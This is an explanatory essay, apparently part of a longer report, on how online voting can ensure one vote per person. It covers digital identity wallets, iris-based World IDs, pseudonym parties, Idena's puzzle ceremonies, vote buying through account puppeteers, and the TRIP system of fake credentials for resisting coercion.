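The European Union is building a system that could carry such credentials, called the Digital Identity Wallet. It is an optional phone app that stores official documents and lets people confirm facts from them. Every member state is supposed to offer one by December 24, 2026. On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that a senior Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

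Other sources are slightly more positive. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three countries had delivered a wallet. Certification may explain the difference, since three countries had applied for official approval by May, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by RIA, the Estonian state's IT authority. Of 42 recommendations, the Council of the EU rated progress as "significant" only on the wallet.

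Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that digital rights groups had warned that the wallet's privacy safeguards were not ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track. A wallet that shows a site someone's identity card reveals far more than a vote requires. To support anonymous voting, the wallet would also need a one-per-person credential and nullifiers.

### Is one identity per person too strict?

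Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, thinks zero-knowledge proofs solve many problems with digital identity, but he objects to limiting each person to one identity. An ordinary person can open about five Google accounts today and keep some separate from their public life. If every site required a one-per-person credential and allowed only one account per credential, people would have less pseudonymity than they do now, even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

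The rule also makes coercion easier. A government or an employer could demand a person's secret and use it to calculate all their pseudonyms. Buterin points out that the US government has begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. If elections published unencrypted ballots beside their nullifiers, anyone with the secret could also see every vote the person had cast in them.

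Buterin would prefer N identities to cost N², so that if one costs $1, ten cost $100 and a thousand cost $1 million. If the price per vote is constant, somebody with ten times the resources can buy ten times as many votes. They also have ten times as much at stake in the result, so their incentive to manipulate it is 100 times as large. Buterin thinks "pluralistic identity" comes close to this quadratic cost. Sites would accept many kinds of evidence, such as passports, accounts elsewhere and endorsements from a community. Most people could provide a few, but each further one would be harder to get.

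McMullen, in a reply also titled *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, agrees that identity should stay plural. McMullen runs an identity company, so has a commercial interest in the question. Adler and colleagues had already suggested that a site could allow several accounts per credential. Buterin answers that if everybody knows the limit is five, a coercer can demand all five. Designers could also require the site to take part in calculating each pseudonym, so that users could not prove on their own which account was theirs. Buterin accepts that this would make coercion harder, but not impossible, and the site would have to keep a service running.

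The objection is strong for social media, where people may need a second account to speak freely, but weaker for elections, where they don't need a second ballot. This follows Nick Szabo's distinction between a forum and a voting booth. A state could use strict credentials for voting and bar other sites from demanding them. But sites might come to demand them anyway, and Buterin worries most about a single form of identity becoming nearly universal.

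His alternative is also weak in elections because a buyer could get more identities by splitting the money among helpers. One person with $1 million could buy 1,000 identities, but 100 helpers with $10,000 each could buy 100 apiece, or 10,000 in total. The rising price also requires someone to know which identities are a person's second or third, as do the Sybil costs that Kwon and colleagues studied.

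### When several issuers certify the same person

Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers, so that no single issuer has too much power. But their limit is one credential per person per issuer, so somebody with credentials from five issuers can appear as five people. A forum can probably tolerate that. In an election where 600 people vote yes and 400 vote no, 51 of the no voters could each use five credentials and win 604 to 600.

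Passports have the same flaw, because a person with two citizenships can have two. In the EU, each country must offer its digital identity wallet to residents as well as citizens, so a Latvian living in Estonia may qualify for both countries' wallets.

Issuers can prevent this only if they can recognise the same person. Vozda, Peresini and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Uniqueness*, calculate the nullifier from an official identifier, such as a national identity number, instead of a secret on the phone. A new credential with the same identifier gives the same nullifier. A plain hash would be unsafe, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a laptop could try them all within an hour. Several servers therefore hold parts of a secret key and together compute the nullifier without seeing the identifier. In the team's three-server prototype, a desktop computer took about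 65 seconds to build the proof, and the registry rejected a repeated nullifier.

The guarantee holds only if the issuers coordinate so that each person has the same identifier with all of them and no two people share one. This coordination takes away much of the independence that was the reason for having several issuers. An issuer can also run its list of identifiers through the system to learn which nullifier belongs to whom. Two countries that number their citizens separately would still give a dual citizen two votes.

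## Can people be verified as unique without government papers?

Several projects tie each vote to a person's body instead of a document, because a dual citizen can have two passports but only one body. This could also let in people who have no documents. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that 1.1 billion people have problems with official identity papers.

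A procedure for verifying that people are unique without government papers is called proof of personhood. Siddarth and colleagues write that it needs a task that is easy for a person to do once, hard for the same person to do twice, and hard for a program to do at all. The task might be looking into a scanner, showing up somewhere at a set time, solving puzzles, or convincing existing members.

### From an eye to a World ID

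The World project, formerly Worldcoin, identifies people by scanning their irises with a ball-shaped device called the Orb. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, makes the Orb. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* quotes the founders as hoping that the project will help to "enable global democratic processes".

To join, a person installs an app, finds an Orb and looks into it. The Orb checks that it is facing a living human and photographs both irises in infrared light. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an older version of the project's white paper, describes the next steps:

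1. Software works out which pixels show the iris and which show the pupil, eyelids or lashes. It rejects blurred pictures.
2. It unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, so that the size of the pupil and the distance from the camera matter less.
3. Filters measure the texture at many points and record two binary digits for each. Annett, Keagle and Giordano, in *The Orb's Eye*, give the length of the resulting iris code as 12,800 digits.
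4. The system compares the new code with every code already enrolled and works out what share of the digits differ.
5. If no enrolled code is too similar, the person receives a World ID, a kind of personhood credential.

The codes of two different eyes are like two series of coin tosses, so about half of their digits differ. People tilt their heads, so the software tries several rotations and keeps the best fit, which lowers the average difference to 45%. Two scans of the same eye, taken weeks apart, typically differ in about 20% of their digits. The designers have to set a threshold between these two figures. If the system declares a match whenever fewer than 38% of the digits differ, two different eyes will match about once in six million comparisons. With a threshold of 30%, the rate is one in a billion, according to *Quick Primer*, an introduction to the method on a University of Cambridge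 website.

### One in a billion, many times over

An error rate of one in a billion sounds negligible, but as with Aadhaar, wrongful matches become more common as the database grows. If p is the chance of a false match in one comparison and n people are enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest newcomer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to n × p when that product is small. With p at one in a billion and 10 million people enrolled, it is 1%. The first 10 million applicants have it easier on average, because early ones face a smaller database, but about 50,000 of them would still be turned away. With a billion people enrolled, the system would reject 63% of honest newcomers.

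Using both eyes solves most of this problem. If the system rejects a newcomer only when both eyes match those of the same enrolled person, and errors in the two eyes are independent, the rate falls to p², or one in a billion billion. But a cheat can then get a second World ID if the system misses just one eye. Rejecting anyone with even one matching eye catches more cheats, but WorldDAO calculates that this rule becomes unworkable after a few million users.

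The white paper gives single-eye error rates for three systems. The table shows what they imply for a database of a billion people if both eyes must match and the two eyes' errors are independent.

| Source of the single-eye rates | Honest newcomers rejected | Repeat applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| John Daugman, who invented iris codes | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| An algorithm from the company NEC | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 11 |
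| Worldcoin's early, cautious estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

NEC's algorithm may look worse than the others at catching cheats only because its threshold for a match is stricter. A stricter threshold is less likely to mistake an honest newcomer for someone already registered, but it also makes it easier for people to register twice.

Errors in the two eyes are probably not fully independent, since poor light or a moving head can spoil both pictures. Testing both eyes together avoids the need to assume independence. In a 2018 test with 160,000 people enrolled, NIST set each algorithm to wrongly flag one newcomer in 1,000. The best one missed about one in 150 people who were already enrolled. With 18 million people enrolled, the same setting would wrongly flag about one newcomer in nine, so the operator would have to tighten the threshold and miss more people trying to enroll again. Newer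 software does somewhat better. In 2023 the vendor Neurotechnology reported missing one enrolled person in 300, though at a setting that wrongly flagged one newcomer in 100, according to Biometric Update's *As iris biometrics takes on greater prominence, Neurotechnology touts NIST results*.

World's own figures are far better. Its developers tested 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and found no errors. The white paper also gives a false match rate of one in 40 trillion. At that rate, only one newcomer in 40,000 would be wrongly rejected from a database of a billion. The Orb takes much sharper pictures than most iris scanners, so it may well outperform the systems in NIST's test. But 303 people have only 606 eyes, which make about 183,000 different pairs, so most of the 2.5 million comparisons must have repeated the same pairs of eyes. A test of that size cannot confirm a rate of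 one in 40 trillion, which has to come from a statistical model. There is good reason to trust such models, since *Quick Primer* reports that NIST confirmed their predictions in a trillion comparisons.

The rate of missed repeats is harder to trust, because cheats don't behave like test subjects. If a duplicate check fails to recognise a returning person's eye, it issues a second ID, whereas a phone would stay locked. Anything that makes a scan less accurate helps a cheat. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* mentions eye disorders and alcohol, which widens the pupil. A cheat can also try again after a rejection unless the operator bans everyone it rejects, including honest people the system has wrongly matched.

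Error rates can also differ between populations. *Ethnicity and Iris Uniqueness* found that iris codes from a West African population varied somewhat less than others, which makes false matches more likely. A very small change in the threshold compensated for this, but the operator has to know to make it. People without a usable iris need another way to enroll, and each exception creates another opportunity for fraud.

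### Irises that belong to nobody

A duplicate check tests only whether an iris is already in the database, so it cannot catch an invented one. An attacker who could feed random codes into the system would pass easily, because each code would differ from every enrolled code in about half of its digits. Keeping out invented people therefore depends entirely on the Orb, which has to detect a living eye and sign only genuine scans.

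Ford doubts that any hardware could withstand a determined attacker who has the device. World's designers partly agree. They expect that determined attackers may spoof or compromise the Orb despite its heat sensors and other protections, according to their white paper, which Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman quote in *Compressed to 0*. The operator can cancel all the IDs that a compromised Orb issued, but this also removes the real people who used it. Someone must also notice the fake IDs, which is difficult because they have no owners to complain and good ones leave no duplicates to find.

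Ford also objects to the database because people cannot change their irises if their data leaks. World has tried to reduce this risk. Forrester quotes the company as saying that the Orb sends the pictures to the user's phone and then deletes them, while several separate parties compare encrypted codes without seeing the underlying data. This protects privacy much better than a central store of photographs, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the database for invented people.

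### Whom the Orb reaches

About 18 million people, roughly one in 450 worldwide, had verified themselves at one of World's Orbs by April 2026, as Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reported. The company had planned to verify a billion, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which suggests that reluctance to hand over biometric data and the need to visit in person have slowed the project. World opened its app to people in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but users still need an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

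Government restrictions have also kept people from enrolling. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop scanning. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same in May 2024 after finding that the project collected more biometric data than it needed. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans, and in May 2025, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. These decisions had sound reasons, but a worldwide vote that relied on World IDs would exclude most residents of any country where the Orbs are switched off. People who live far from an Orb would also have trouble proving they are unique, as people without passports do.

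### Pseudonym parties

Ford's alternative doesn't measure bodies at all. It only requires them to be somewhere. He and Jacob Strauss proposed pseudonym parties in 2008, and they rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. For an event with a few hundred people, the procedure is as follows:

1. People gather in an enclosed area, such as a lobby, before a published deadline. Nobody asks for their names, and they may wear masks.
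2. At the deadline, the organisers close the entrances.
3. People leave one at a time. Each shows a fresh random code on their phone, and an organiser scans one code per person.
4. The organisers publish the list of codes. Each code is a token worth one vote until the next event, perhaps a month later.

The club member who generated 21 extra keys could have only one key scanned at a pseudonym party. A dishonest organiser could still add 21 codes to the list, but anybody who had counted the 100 people in the room would know that 21 of the 121 entries were false. Voters could not check the ballot box this way because they had no headcount.

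Larger events need more exits. With 20 lines and six seconds per scan, 10,000 people could leave in 50 minutes. Larger events also make fraud easier. If observers filming the crowd can count it only to within 1%, the organisers can add about 100 tokens without much risk, so observers must count people at the exits, where they pass one by one.

A national or worldwide vote would need events in many towns with the same deadline, so that people couldn't drive from one to the next and collect a token at each. A single worldwide deadline would always fall in the middle of the night somewhere. Ford suggests changing the hour each time the events are held, or dividing the world into three regions with separate deadlines and accepting that a few people near the borders will collect two tokens.

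Organisers in one town might also invent an event and support it with AI-generated video. Ford proposes drawing volunteers by lot and secretly sending them to watch events in other towns. If a tenth of events receive such a visitor each month, a group that invents one every month has a 28% chance of escaping detection for a year. The penalty for getting caught would have to be severe, or the visits more frequent. Ordinary travellers who drop in would also help.

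The method is good at ensuring that no one is counted twice, but less good at including everyone. It needs no papers, money or usable fingerprints, and a person who has lost everything can still attend the next event. But nurses on shift, carers, prisoners and people too ill to travel would miss it. Ford proposes letting some absentees prove by location tracking and witnesses that they were at work, but this takes away the privacy that the parties are meant to protect. Holding events at different hours helps people whose shifts vary, but not those who can never leave home.

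Ford, one of the inventors of pseudonym parties, informally compared seven approaches and found that only pseudonym parties could meet all four of his goals: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. He admits that the designers of the other approaches may not have shared those goals. His ranking is plausible, but the method still needs to be tried in many towns at once.

### Six puzzles in two minutes

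Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, moved the simultaneous event online. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman describe how it works. Nikulin is one of Idena's founders, and both Nikulin and Berman own its coins. A newcomer needs an invitation, then takes part in ceremonies held every one to three weeks. All participants log in at the same moment, currently 15:00 UTC, and have two minutes to solve six puzzles.

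Each puzzle shows the same pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story. Other participants create the puzzles, starting from two random words. After the two minutes, the participants decide the correct answers among themselves, and a puzzle counts fully towards rewards only if at least three quarters of them agree. An account becomes "verified" after two ceremonies and "human" after four, and gradually loses its status if its owner stops attending.

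The puzzles are meant to stop programs, and the shared two minutes to stop people with several accounts. Someone with two accounts would have to solve twelve puzzles in the time everyone else has for six. A few unusually quick people can do this. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the limit at two accounts, or very rarely three, though they based this on anecdotes and would welcome a proper study. Testing everyone at the same time also avoids the flaw Douceur found in tests taken one after another.

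This method also excludes some people. A session at 15:00 UTC falls at midnight in Tokyo. Participants have 20 seconds per puzzle, so someone with a slow connection can lose their vote, and blind people can't see the pictures.

No bot had managed to create accounts on Idena by May 2022, the end of the period Ohlhaver and colleagues studied. Three years later, researchers at ETH Zurich tested AI models on Idena's puzzles. The best single model chose the right order 78% of the time and a combination of 15 models reached 85%, compared with 95% for people.

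Those scores would already have been high enough to be useful to an attacker. Suppose a ceremony requires at least five correct answers out of six. A person who is right 95% of the time would pass 97% of ceremonies, and a program that is right 78% of the time would pass 61%. If an attacker entered 1,000 such programs in four ceremonies, about 135 would pass all four.

Once a program can solve the puzzles, the shared two minutes no longer matter, because one computer can run many copies of the program at once. The defence then depends on the puzzles and the supply of invitations. AI models have improved a great deal since the ETH test, so relying on these puzzles in an election now would be unwise. Harder puzzles might keep programs out for a while, but would also exclude more people.

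### Vouching by video

In Proof of Humanity, which opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2021, people verify one another. An applicant submits a photograph and a short video, pays a refundable deposit, and finds an existing member to vouch for them. For a few days, anyone can challenge the application, for example because the applicant is already registered or doesn't exist. Jurors from an online court called Kleros decide any challenge, and a successful challenger takes the deposit.

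The reward gives strangers a reason to look for fakes, which most vouching systems don't do. But the deposit excludes some poor applicants. Kleros also picks jurors with a probability proportional to the coins they have staked, so wealthier people, who can stake more, have more say in deciding who counts as a person.

Finding duplicates is also difficult. Nobody can remember 10,000 faces, so challengers need face recognition software. A good system wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in 1,000. Among 10,000 members, it would match each honest newcomer to about ten other people, and somebody would have to compare the videos by eye.

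Ford's more basic objection to vouching is that people can't testify to what someone has kept from them. Ann's colleagues can confirm that she plays the piano if they have heard her play, but they can't confirm that she doesn't, since she may play at home. Similarly, they can vouch that Ann exists, but not that she has no other account under a name they have never heard. Ford adds that they shouldn't have to, because it would require friends to watch one another for signs of a second identity.

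One person can also get others to vouch for them under several names, as with PGP keys. Ford points out that this would work on BrightID, which verifies its members in online video gatherings.

AI-generated video makes this easier still. Instead of disguising a real face, a cheat can use a program to invent one that resembles nobody in the register. A face search will then find no match, leaving the video as the only evidence that the person exists. Live calls are not much safer. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, who seemed to be colleagues, were AI-generated. That employee had some idea of how the colleagues should look and sound, whereas someone vouching for a stranger has nothing to compare the video with. An organiser can ask applicants to turn their heads or hold up an object,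 but software that can fake this once can repeat it for a thousand invented people. Remote checks of this kind now offer little protection against a capable attacker.

### Small meetings and how an attacker could take over

Encointer, which issues local digital currencies, avoids fake video by having people meet in person. It assigns members at random to small groups, so no organiser has to manage a crowd. The groups meet at the same time in different places, so nobody can attend two meetings, and the members of each group confirm who came.

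Ford nevertheless argues that an attacker could gradually take over any system of this kind. These systems assign accounts to groups, and some groups will by chance contain only the attacker's accounts, which can confirm one another without anyone attending the meeting. The attacker can also exploit the absences allowed for honest members who are ill or busy. If an account holder has to attend only half of the meetings, one hired helper can keep two accounts active by posing as a different person each time.

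Suppose a system has 900 honest accounts and an attacker has 100. Members meet in pairs and must attend half the time, so the attacker needs 50 attendances per round. About ten of the attacker's accounts will be paired with each other and can be recorded as attending without anyone leaving home, so 40 helpers are enough. If each account earns $50 per monthly round, the attacker receives $5,000. Even after paying each helper $50, the attacker has $3,000 left to spend on more accounts.

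| Attacker's accounts | Share of all accounts | Helpers needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 40 |
| 300 | 25% | 75 |
| 450 | 33% | 75 |
| 600 | 40% | 60 |
| 900 | 50% | almost none |

The number of helpers stops rising once the attacker has about a third of the accounts, and Ford expects the cost to level off at the same point. The attacker can then add accounts without hiring anyone else. Ford concludes that such systems will probably fall eventually unless honest membership keeps growing faster than the attacker's.

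Larger groups help a lot. In a group of four, a fake account meets only other fakes if all three of its companions are fake. If the attacker has 10% of the accounts, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. (Ford's footnote mistakenly gives one in 10,000.) The attacker would need 79% of the accounts for empty meetings to supply half of the required attendances. But one helper could still keep two accounts active from the start, so the attacker would still make a profit to reinvest.

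Encointer limits how many newcomers can join each meeting, so that people who have attended before outnumber them. This slows an attacker, but it also slows honest growth, and a fake account that has got through one meeting no longer counts as a newcomer. A stricter rule would require members to attend every meeting. In the example with pairs, the attacker would then need 90 helpers for 100 accounts, which leaves hardly any advantage, but the system would also expel anyone who missed a meeting through illness. Paying members nothing would remove the income that the attacker reinvests, although an attacker who wanted to win a vote might have money from elsewhere.

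Pseudonym parties avoid the problem because they keep no accounts from one event to the next. Someone who misses a party loses one period's vote and can return to the next without penalty. An attacker can still buy votes by hiring people to attend, but has to pay a real person for each vote because each attendee gets only one token per event.

Ford treats Idena as another system of pairs, but his argument applies less directly to it. In the design that Ohlhaver and colleagues describe, the whole network settles the answers, so two fake accounts can't simply approve each other. An attacker who created 10% of the puzzles would know in advance, on average, fewer than one answer in a typical set of six. Power in Idena did become concentrated, but this was because puppeteers paid real participants for control of their accounts.

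### Voters who can be copied

All these methods assume that each voter has one body and that nobody can copy it. An iris scan relies on a person having only one pair of eyes, and a pseudonym party relies on a person being in only one place at a time. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), point out that this assumption would not hold for digital minds, which are conscious or otherwise morally important minds that run on computers. If such minds could vote, one could make a million copies of itself before an election, and every copy would be a real individual with its own claim to a ballot. A society that let them vote would have to limit copying or give up the rule of one vote for each mind.

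## What if verified people sell or hand over their votes?

An election can include every eligible person, give each exactly one vote, and still let someone else decide the result. For example, the club that voted 60 to 40 would fail the condition of control if someone paid eleven yes voters to vote no. A cheat needs about half as many bought votes as Sybils, because each bought vote also takes one away from the other side. Overturning a result of 52,500 to 47,500 would take 5,001 Sybils or 2,501 bought votes.

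Ohlhaver and colleagues documented such a failure on Idena, the blockchain that verifies people by having them all solve puzzles at the same time. Their account runs from Idena's launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. They call someone who controls verified people's accounts a puppeteer, and those people puppets.

### Idena's hidden pools

Idena paid its members in its own coin for passing each ceremony and for running a node, a program that helps keep the blockchain's records. All payments were public. As the network grew, batches of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, and the coins then went to exchanges. The timing suggested that one program was operating all the accounts in a batch, which would require their private keys. Some modified copies of Idena's software also let people solve the puzzles but hid the keys from them. In December 2020,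 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, whom the operator paid in local currency.

Nobody knew how many such pools there were, so in March 2021 Idena gave them a reason to operate openly. Accounts could now join a pool whose operator ran one node for everyone, which saved money, but the whole pool had only one vote. The operator received the members' rewards and could close their accounts, but no longer needed their keys. The blockchain listed every pool's members.

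Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operator held the members' keys anyway:

- Accounts joined the pool, or closed, simultaneously or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator coins they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them.
- When an account closed, its locked deposit went to the operator.
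- The operator kept the members' rewards and often sent them on to an exchange.

Of the 31 pools, 29 showed all four signs and the other two showed at least the first and third. One of those two belonged to an Egyptian operator who had shared a video of children taking part. Payments between pools revealed that some had the same operator, so the 31 pools counted as 23 entities.

In May 2022 those 23 made up less than 0.6% of the network's separate entities, but they controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Just three of them, one Russian, one Indonesian and one of unknown origin, controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The votes looked very different, because each pool had only one:

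| May 2022 | Accounts | Rewards | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo accounts | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small "family" pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

The puppeteers had therefore gained much of Idena's money but very little of its voting power. If every account had kept its vote, 23 operators could have cast about 40% of the votes.

### Did the members know what they had given up?

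An operator can hold someone's key without being a puppeteer. A member might knowingly hand it over to avoid looking after it, as many people leave their coins with an exchange. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this is unlikely for the 31 pools. An honest service would probably advertise, and some of its customers would complain about missing money, but the researchers found no advertisements, lawsuits or complaints. The pools they could locate were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, where a cheated member would struggle to sue. The Russian and Indonesian operators, who together had about 14% of all accounts, also said they paid people to take part.

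The evidence is strongest for that 14%. For the rest of the 40%, there is good evidence that operators held the keys, but the researchers inferred from silence what the members knew, and they did not search the community's channels systematically. The 40% could also be too low, because it excludes 84 medium-sized pools that had low balances like those of the puppeteered pools and contained another 21.5% of accounts.

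Nikulin and Berman have a financial interest in Idena, but this is little reason to doubt their main result, which reflects badly on Idena and rests on public records. It is a stronger reason to be cautious about their claim that no bots got in, because that claim makes the technology look sound and the failure purely social.

The protocol paid roughly $2 to $14 per account per round in the later part of the study. The operators' payments to their workers are unknown. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median wage at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so half an hour of work would have cost an operator about $0.36 in Indonesia or $1.09 in Russia. One Indonesian operator claimed more than 1,400 paid accounts. If that operator paid workers the median wage for half an hour per account, the operator could have kept between about $2,300 and $19,000 per round, before other costs.

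These rewards limit how far the result generalises. Idena's puppeteers were after income, and they gave up nearly all their votes to run their pools more cheaply. Puppeteers would earn nothing from an election that doesn't pay voters, so only someone who cares about the outcome has a reason to pay for votes. Such people exist, and Idena suggests that they could buy votes cheaply. The $4.2 million that the broadband industry spent on comments to the FCC would pay nearly four million people for half an hour at the Russian median wage.

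### A deposit that stopped sales but not rentals

Idena's designers had expected people to sell their accounts, so the system locked a fifth of everything an account earned as a deposit. Withdrawing the deposit ended the account's verified status. Suppose Ann's account has $50 locked in it and she sells the key for $30. She can keep a copy of the key and withdraw the $50 after the sale, leaving the buyer with an unverified account, so a sensible buyer won't pay. The deposit also grew with the account's age, which made the most established accounts the hardest to sell.

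The defence assumes the verified person has the key. A puppeteer can create the account, keep the key from the start, and hire Ann only to solve the puzzles. Without the key, she can't withdraw the deposit, and she may not know there is one. The change log of one modified version of Idena's software mentions removing "dangerous buttons". Less careful operators took a risk. One complained of a theft, but the transactions suggested that a member had obtained the account's key and left with the deposit and the pool's rewards.

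Regular ceremonies also made accounts harder to sell, because a buyer would soon need a person to pass the next one. But they also let puppeteers offer people steady work. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that renting people became the next best option once selling accounts was difficult, so a system with a busy market in accounts may have weaker protections than Idena had.

### World IDs for sale

World, which verifies people by scanning their irises, has faced repeated reports of verified accounts being sold. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite May 2023 news coverage of sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offering verifications from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that the price was once $30. In April 2026, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT alleged a black market in verified accounts, as Basu reported in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin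 In Hot Water* (2026). The evidence was a screenshot of accounts offered for as little as $0.50, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*.

An advertisement doesn't prove that the account works or that anyone bought it, and a price of $0.50 might indicate a scam as easily as a glut. The reports make it likely that some trade exists, but they don't establish how large it is.

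World's main countermeasure is a face check, which Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* describes as a response to both sales and thefts of World IDs. The check compares a selfie with signed pictures from the Orb that are kept only on the user's phone, according to Tools for Humanity's *User Terms And Conditions*. A buyer with a different face should fail. But WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* says each site decides whether to use such a check. World's white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, also concedes that the phone may not be running the right software or showing real camera images.

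In April 2026 World added account recovery and key replacement, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. These features may deter buyers, who would face the same risk as on Idena if a seller could recover the account after taking the money. The deterrent works only if recovery depends on the seller's body and not on something the buyer also receives.

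Neither measure does much against renting. A puppeteer can pay the real owner to take a selfie whenever a site asks for one, just as Idena's operators paid people to turn up for ceremonies.

### Why a secret ballot is hard to sell

Polling stations make it hard for a vote buyer to check how the seller voted. Someone who takes $20 to vote no can go into the booth, vote yes and keep the money. This discourages vote buying even when nobody is caught, because a buyer who can't check the vote has little reason to pay for it. The protection is imperfect because voters can photograph their ballots, and a buyer can reward a whole village according to its published result, which is one reason to combine small counts before publishing them.

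Cryptographers call a voting system receipt-free if voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022) explain in *TRIP* that this isn't enough, because a coercer can also order someone not to vote, to cast an invalid ballot, or to hand over the means of voting. In a coercion-resistant system, the coercer can't tell whether the voter obeyed, even if the voter wants to prove it.

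People who vote from home don't have the privacy of a booth, so a husband can watch his wife fill in a postal ballot, and a party worker can use an offer of help to influence a vote. Online voting adds another difficulty, because a proof that reassures a voter can also convince a buyer. For example, if the club publishes its anonymous ballots beside their nullifiers, Ann can prove how she voted by showing a buyer her secret number. Software could check such proofs and pay sellers automatically, so buyers wouldn't need to meet them.

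In Estonia, where only a person's last online ballot counts, a voter can obey a coercer and then secretly change the vote. This works against a brief visit from a party worker, but not against someone who stays until voting closes or keeps the voter's identity card until then.

Family members are well placed to buy or coerce votes. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 150 people in a suburban park in Boston. In it, 26% had experienced some form of coercion or vote buying or knew someone who had, and the most common source was family, at 15%. The sample was not representative, the definition was broad enough to include unions that told members how to vote, and several respondents could have been describing the same person's experience. The survey therefore doesn't show how many votes are coerced, but it suggests that the coercer is often someone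 who lives with the voter.

### Real and fake credentials

TRIP, a registration system for online voting, moves the private booth from voting day to registration. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP*, describe how a voter leaves with one real voting credential and as many fake ones as they like:

1. An official checks Ann's identity and gives her a ticket for a booth with a kiosk inside. She may not use her own devices there.
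2. To make the real credential, the kiosk prints a symbol and a first code. Ann picks an envelope with the same symbol from a large pile and scans the random code printed on it. The kiosk then prints the rest of the receipt.
3. To make a fake credential, Ann scans an envelope first, and the kiosk prints the whole receipt at once.
4. She puts each receipt in its envelope and marks the envelopes so that she can tell them apart.
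5. At home, she loads the real credential onto a phone she trusts. She can give or sell a fake one to anybody.

Each credential has its own signing key, but all the credentials from one visit carry the same tag, an encrypted copy of the real credential's public key. After the election, several independent servers shuffle the tags and ballots so that nobody can connect them to names, then count only the ballots whose key matches a tag. A ballot cast with a fake credential matches no tag and isn't counted, but the coercer who watched Ann cast it can't tell that it was fake.

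Ann also needs to know that her "real" credential isn't a fake, since a dishonest kiosk could keep the real one for itself. The order of printing tells her. A standard proof of this kind reuses the equation for checking signatures. Let K be the credential's public key and P the servers' public key. The kiosk picks a secret number x and makes the tag from two points, U = xB and V = K + xP. It must then show that the same x fits both equations:

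1. The kiosk picks a random number r and prints R₁ = rB and R₂ = rP.
2. Ann's envelope supplies a random number h.
3. The kiosk prints S = r + hx.

Ann's phone later checks that SB = R₁ + hU and SP = R₂ + h(V − K). If the credential has a different key, K′, no x fits both equations, and a kiosk that prints R₁ and R₂ before seeing h has practically no chance of passing. But a kiosk that sees h first can choose S at random and work backwards, setting R₁ = SB − hU and R₂ = SP − h(V − K′). Both checks then succeed. Ann used the same trick to fake Ben's half of the proof when she voted anonymously. She knows which receipt is real because she saw the order of the steps, but she can't prove it to anyone else because the finished receipts look alike.

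In the Boston study, 120 of the participants used fake credentials in a mock election. Of these, 96% understood what the credentials were for, but 10% voted with a fake one by mistake. In a real election, those votes would go uncounted without the voters knowing. Such mistakes could change the result if one side made more of them. Suppose 52,500 people vote yes and 47,500 vote no. If 15% of the yes voters and 5% of the no voters use the wrong credential, no wins by 45,125 to 44,625. The study tested people within minutes of registering, whereas real voters would have to remember their markings for years.

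Some participants used a kiosk that secretly issued only fakes. Of those who had seen a video warning about this, 47% noticed and reported it. If each voter noticed and reported independently at that rate, a kiosk that cheated ten voters would go unreported about once in 570 times. Most voters who missed the problem would therefore still benefit from other voters' reports.

A coercer might search Ann as she leaves the office. For such cases, *Votegral* (Merino, 2025) describes an option that lets voters assign their vote to a political party while still in the booth and leave with only fake credentials. The system publishes how many people did this, which gives the public some evidence of how common severe coercion is. However, voters who use this option have to trust the kiosk.

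TRIP gives each person a credential alone in a booth, and Merino and colleagues suggest combining it with pseudonym parties, where people prove they are unique by gathering at the same time. Receiving credentials in private could have protected Idena's members from operators who kept their keys, but only if Idena had not paid rewards. With rewards, an operator could tell the real credential from the fakes by seeing which one earned money. If the fakes earned money too, everyone would make as many as possible, and the system would be paying Sybils.

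### Is stopping puppeteers the same as stopping collusion?

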